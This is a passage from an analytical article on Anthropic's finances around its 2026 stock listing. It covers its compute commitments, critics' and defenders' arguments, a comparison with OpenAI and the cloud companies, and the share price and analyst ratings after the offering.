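Scherer doubts that demand will be large enough, and cites a study in which the share of Americans using AI at work fell from 46% to 33% between the summers of 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's revenue rose 12-fold over roughly the same period. Both can be true if fewer people use AI but the remaining users use far more of it. A company that charges by usage can do well this way for a long time, though it becomes more dependent on its heaviest users.

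Scherer's claim about the slowdown is better supported. Growth could have "slowed to a crawl" even in a quarter when revenue rose 47%. If sales rose steeply until June and then leveled off, the third-quarter total would still be well above the second. Goldman's forecast, which leaves room for growth of only about 10% in the fourth quarter, fits that pattern. Mowshowitz thought growth was more likely to pick up again.

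Other critics accept that Anthropic can pay but doubt that the spending will earn enough. Ken Mahoney, who runs an investment firm, told Chittum that too much about the company was still unknown. He cited a Financial Times column that estimated Anthropic would need more than $600 billion of annual revenue for an adequate return on its commitments. That is almost nine times its third-quarter pace and nearly four times the $161 billion it needs to break even from late 2027.

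The YouTube commentator Kevin Paffrath counted the cost of compute twice when he estimated how long Anthropic would take to pay for its commitments. He started with about $800 billion of commitments and subtracted $231 billion for cash and the expected share sale, which left $569 billion. He then assumed revenue of $80 billion a year and a net profit margin of 40%, and concluded that filling the gap would take about 17 years of profits. But net profit is what remains after a company has paid for its compute, so he had already subtracted that cost once. He was still optimistic about Anthropic, and saw the fall in share prices after the Blackstone report as a chance to buy.

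About $188 billion of Anthropic's $900 billion in commitments is due in the two years from October 2026. The rest is due later, some of it as late as 2045. Craig Manchuck, a fund manager, overstated the pace when he asked the Wall Street Journal how anyone could price a company that had committed to spend $900 billion "over the next two years".

### The defenders

In Anthropic's defense, Mowshowitz argues that the company is profitable and has spent very little of the money it raised. It reached revenue of $11.6 billion a quarter while using only about $10 billion of investors' money, so it has been far more frugal than its total commitments suggest.

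The record is accurate, but it comes from a period when the bills were much smaller. Anthropic's compute expense in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to about $18 billion a year, a quarter of what it owes for the 12 months after September. Whether Anthropic was profitable also depends on the measure, since its operations brought in cash in the first half but it had an operating loss. Its savings are the stronger part of the defense because they would still be there if growth stopped, and they are why the no-growth case in the stress test does not end in default.

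In *Chasing New Frontiers*, an analysis for the research firm Morningstar, Khan (2026) goes further and counts the compute contracts among Anthropic's strengths. He gives the company a "narrow" economic moat, Morningstar's term for a competitive advantage that should last about ten years. He is confident that Anthropic will earn more than its cost of capital over that time because of its fast research, pricing power with large companies and multiyear compute deals. He expects businesses to keep paying extra for the best models, as they have for other software for two decades.

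Secured capacity is an advantage during a shortage. Whether it remains one depends on the price of compute from 2028 to 2030, when the contracts cost the most. If new chips make the same work much cheaper by then, a competitor that ordered later could charge less than Anthropic and still make a profit. The Amazon contract gives Anthropic some protection because it covers several generations of chips, but the Broadcom leases tie the company to particular hardware for five years.

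Khan and Scherer disagree mainly about whether customers will pay a premium for Anthropic's models. Khan expects that they will, while Scherer sees a crowded market of nearly identical products in which no company can raise its prices. The 85% margin on serving customers in the first half of 2026 supports Khan, but Parekh notes that some analysts put gross margin in the low 60s when they count more costs. A price cut of a third would eliminate more than half of that gross profit.

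### OpenAI and the cloud companies

OpenAI has probably promised more money to the large cloud companies than Anthropic has. In May, the two together had about $1 trillion of unfilled orders with those companies, according to an estimate relayed by The Decoder. Anthropic's share was between $240 billion and $330 billion, depending on whether its Google contract was worth $111 billion or the leaked $200 billion. That leaves roughly $670 billion to $760 billion for OpenAI.

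Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft had reached about $279 billion by the final prospectus. That figure is more comparable with OpenAI's than the $900.9 billion total, which also includes chip leases, buildings, power and smaller suppliers. OpenAI may also have commitments of those kinds, but the cloud companies' order books would not include them.

OpenAI has also had more trouble raising money than Anthropic. MarketWatch's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was struggling to close a funding round at the end of November and had lowered its target from $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Investors were worried about OpenAI's valuation and its ability to raise cash. Anthropic had just raised almost six times as much as OpenAI was seeking, but at a lower valuation than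 investors had expected, which added to the pressure on OpenAI. With larger orders and a smaller fundraising target, OpenAI looks more exposed to a slump, though its planned listing in 2027 or later could change that.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also spending heavily on data centers, but they can pay for them out of large, profitable businesses that existed before the AI boom. If demand for AI fell, they would lose orders from Anthropic and OpenAI but would still have their advertising, retail or software income, whereas Anthropic has only Claude. Paffrath suggested a similar reason for SpaceX's investment-grade ratings from all three large agencies, since SpaceX also earns money from rockets and satellite internet. The large cloud companies can also use spare capacity for other customers, while Anthropic would have to find someone to take over contracts written for its own needs.

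### How investors responded

Investors were worried about the commitments before the listing. On 30 October, the day of the report on Blackstone's warning, the Nasdaq 100 closed down 3.5%. Paffrath blamed the report for part of the fall, but shares had already dropped sharply that day after results from Amazon and Intel raised doubts about the AI boom.

The shares nevertheless sold above the price range Anthropic had given. At $83 each, its 13.2 billion outstanding shares were worth about $1.10 trillion. Cape Fear Advisors put the figure at $1.51 trillion when also counting all the shares Anthropic may still issue, for example to employees and Amazon.

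The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, closed below the offer price at $81.92 on 24 November, and later traded as low as $73.85. They first closed above $100 on 30 November and were at around $110 the next day. Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week*, was already asking whether they would ever fall back to $100.

The compute contracts can explain little of this movement, since their total and payment dates had been public since 10 November and did not change. Technology shares were falling generally when Anthropic's dropped. The rise on 30 November came after Amodei published an essay on AI regulation and before an expected announcement on cybersecurity. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until January. The brokerage Wedbush expected no material effect on revenue unless such delays grew longer.

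Only about 8% of Anthropic's shares were sold in the public offering, so modest buying or selling can move the price a lot. Agreements called lock-ups stop insiders from selling for a set time, and Moadel warned that insider sales could test the recovery once these expire. The price could fall then simply because more shares are for sale.

By 1 December at least a dozen stock analysts recommended buying Anthropic's stock, three were neutral and none recommended selling, according to MarketWatch. Needham set a price target of $150, Canaccord Genuity $135 and Wedbush $120. The analysts mostly cited growth. Scott Berg of Needham pointed to demand for coding agents, and Wedbush said businesses were still at an early stage of adopting AI. Rob Oliver of the investment bank Baird called the company a "vehicle for our boldest dreams and deepest fears" and advised clients to buy.

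These recommendations are compatible with a BB rating. Bondholders receive fixed interest however well Anthropic does, so they care mainly about the chance that it cannot pay. Shareholders can lose their whole investment, but they may accept a fair chance of failure because their possible gain has no limit. If Anthropic's revenue were equally likely to reach $300 billion or fall by a third, its shares could be a reasonable purchase even though its bonds were risky.

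Patience expects the first quarterly report after the listing to show how much of the capacity behind the next 12 months' payments is in service. Investors will then be able to compare those payments with the revenue from that capacity, which they can't do using the share price or the size of the commitments.
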